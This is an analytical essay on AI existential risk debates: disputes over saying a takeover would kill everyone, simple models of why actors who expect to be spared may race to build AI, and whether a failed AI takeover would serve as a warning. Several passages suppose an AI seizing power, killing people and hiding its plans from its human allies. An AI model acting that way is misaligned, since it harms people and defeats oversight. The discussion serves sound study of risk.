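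In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's more detailed models often recommend a delay of up to several years, and his analysis leaves out future generations. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this way of judging outcomes, all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. His calculation still gives a reason to doubt that caring only about present people leads to caution.

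### Should campaigners say that everyone will die?

Before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people were already arguing about its message in the comments under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. Paul Christiano objected that an AI takeover was far from certain to kill everyone. Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about whether a few people might survive in some small corner of space. This mattered little to him compared with the "cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources of the universe that our descendants could reach and use well.

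Another commenter thought this was backwards and wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that we will almost certainly all be killed. If that's false, the commenter argued, saying it is deceptive, because it frightens people into supporting a cause they might otherwise care less about. The commenter compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill every human. The commenter added that Yudkowsky's claim is convenient for people with Soares's priorities, so they ought to check it as carefully as they would an inconvenient one.

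Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he could see for humanity after such a takeover involved what he would call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with poor technology, but he thought this outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He guessed that the many people who say they do would realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

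The experiments partly support both of them. The commenter is right about people's first reaction, since only about a fifth of the American and British public thought extinction was much worse than a catastrophe with survivors. In Soares's favor, the figure rose when people thought about the long term, but only to around half or less unless the researchers also promised a wonderful future. A campaigner speaking to people now shouldn't rely on what they might conclude later.

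In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they didn't mean the title to express complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend about to drink a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, who would then be paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would stop to mention this. The comparison is fair if death is as likely as they think, but less fair if the chance is nearer a half, as Christiano and Greenblatt have estimated in different ways. We forgive exaggeration in a shout because there's no time to be more precise, and that excuse doesn't apply to a book.

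Christiano thinks insisting on certain death adds little to the case against a takeover and draws people into arguments where they look unreasonable. He says a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

Greenblatt goes further. He thinks your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people on average or 90%, or on whether you think 10% of takeovers would lead to extinction or 90%. A takeover would be terrible in any of these cases. This seems right for a citizen deciding whether to support safety rules, but it may not be right for somebody deciding whether to risk a takeover.

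### People who expect to be spared

Here is a constructed illustration, with invented numbers. A government or company can gain 10 by racing to build a powerful AI, and it keeps this gain whatever happens next. Racing has a 0.2 probability of causing a disaster that costs the world 100. If the racer bears the whole loss, it can expect

10 − (0.2 × 100) = −10

so racing doesn't pay. If it expects to bear only 40% of the loss, it can expect

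10 − (0.2 × 40) = +2

and racing pays. Everyone else can expect to lose 12. The disaster is exactly as likely and as large as before, and only the racer's share has changed. The racer breaks even when it expects to bear half the loss.

Greenblatt's two death tolls fall on either side of that line. If the racer expects to share humanity's average fate and cares only about deaths, a 25% toll gives it an expected loss of 5, so racing is worthwhile. A 90% toll gives an expected loss of 18, so it isn't. But survivors of a takeover also lose their power, and the racer should count that too. If it thinks permanent loss of power is more than a third as bad as death, racing isn't worthwhile at either toll. Greenblatt's advice therefore holds only for people who consider disempowerment a serious loss even if they survive.

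*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more detailed model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by skimping on safety, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's progress. The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so no team can hope to be spared.

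A much-simplified version shows what that hope would add. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures its enmity towards the rival. It can win by accepting a probability p of disaster, or hold back and let a careful rival win. Racing pays if e is greater than p. If the team expects to bear only a share k of the loss from a disaster, racing pays if

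e > k × p

With p at 0.2, a team that expects to bear the whole loss races only if e is above 0.2, while a team that expects to bear 40% of it races if e is above 0.08. Expecting to bear less of the loss therefore has the same effect as hating your rivals more. But the share a team expects to bear makes no difference if the rival would run the same risk anyway, because holding back then protects nobody, and any team that would rather win than lose has a reason to race.

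Some people would have good reason to expect to be spared. A ruler who uses obedient AI against a minority can be fairly confident that it won't attack him. Rich people in rich countries will probably suffer less than others if AI causes unemployment and crowded hospitals. The incentive is most dangerous in these cases because the belief behind it is roughly correct.

The belief that one will be spared would be much harder to justify in a takeover. An AI's human allies can't check what it plans to do once it no longer needs them. The people best able to race are also among those an AI would have most reason to fear, because few people know more about how to build a rival to it. A private shelter might protect its owner from a pandemic, but not from machines that search for decades. People who wrongly believe they will be spared may still race.

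Some might race even if they didn't expect to be spared. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation suggests why. An ill 80-year-old who cares only about living longer has little to lose from a disaster and centuries to gain from a success. The post adds that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk to humanity, presumably because a technique could make the gamble just safe enough for someone who would otherwise have waited.

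### Would a partial disaster be a warning?

A disaster that some people survive could lead them to prevent a worse one. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well be too weak to succeed, so many worlds that end up with an all-powerful AI would have had a near miss first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes several checkpoints on any path to extinction by a rogue AI, which would warn people that the danger was becoming more urgent.

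A failed takeover would be strong evidence about AIs' motives, which are harder to test than their abilities. If an AI killed a million people while trying to seize power, nobody could still claim that AIs would never try. But people might also conclude from their victory that their defences work. Developers also train new systems on public writing, so the next AI might learn from news reports why the last one failed.

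People have drawn very different lessons from disasters and near misses. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed few people, but within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands, and two weeks later Stalin set up a committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid killed roughly 15 million people in its first two years, but the organisation's members didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out of it.

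It seems to matter who was in danger. In 1962, the leaders of both superpowers had reason to fear for their own lives. In 1945, the victims lived in a defeated country, and Stalin saw a weapon that his rival had and he didn't. After a massacre by AI-guided drones, governments could likewise condemn it in public and order the drones in private. Even if a disaster leads one country to restrict AI, as in Barak's "hot mess" scenario, a rival may start a secret programme.

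People would also have to agree that AI was to blame. That would be easy if an AI announced that it was taking over, but difficult if hospitals failed after a cyberattack, a disease outbreak and years of budget cuts, because everyone could blame the cause they already disliked. People still dispute Facebook's share of the blame for the violence in Myanmar.

There might be less time to respond than there was after Covid or the missile crisis. If AI systems were improving quickly, a five-year negotiation could finish several generations of models too late. For a disaster to serve as a warning, it would have to be clearly caused by AI, come early enough to leave time for a response, and frighten the people in charge without removing them from power. Thousands of deaths among people who live far away and can't vote in their elections might not frighten them.
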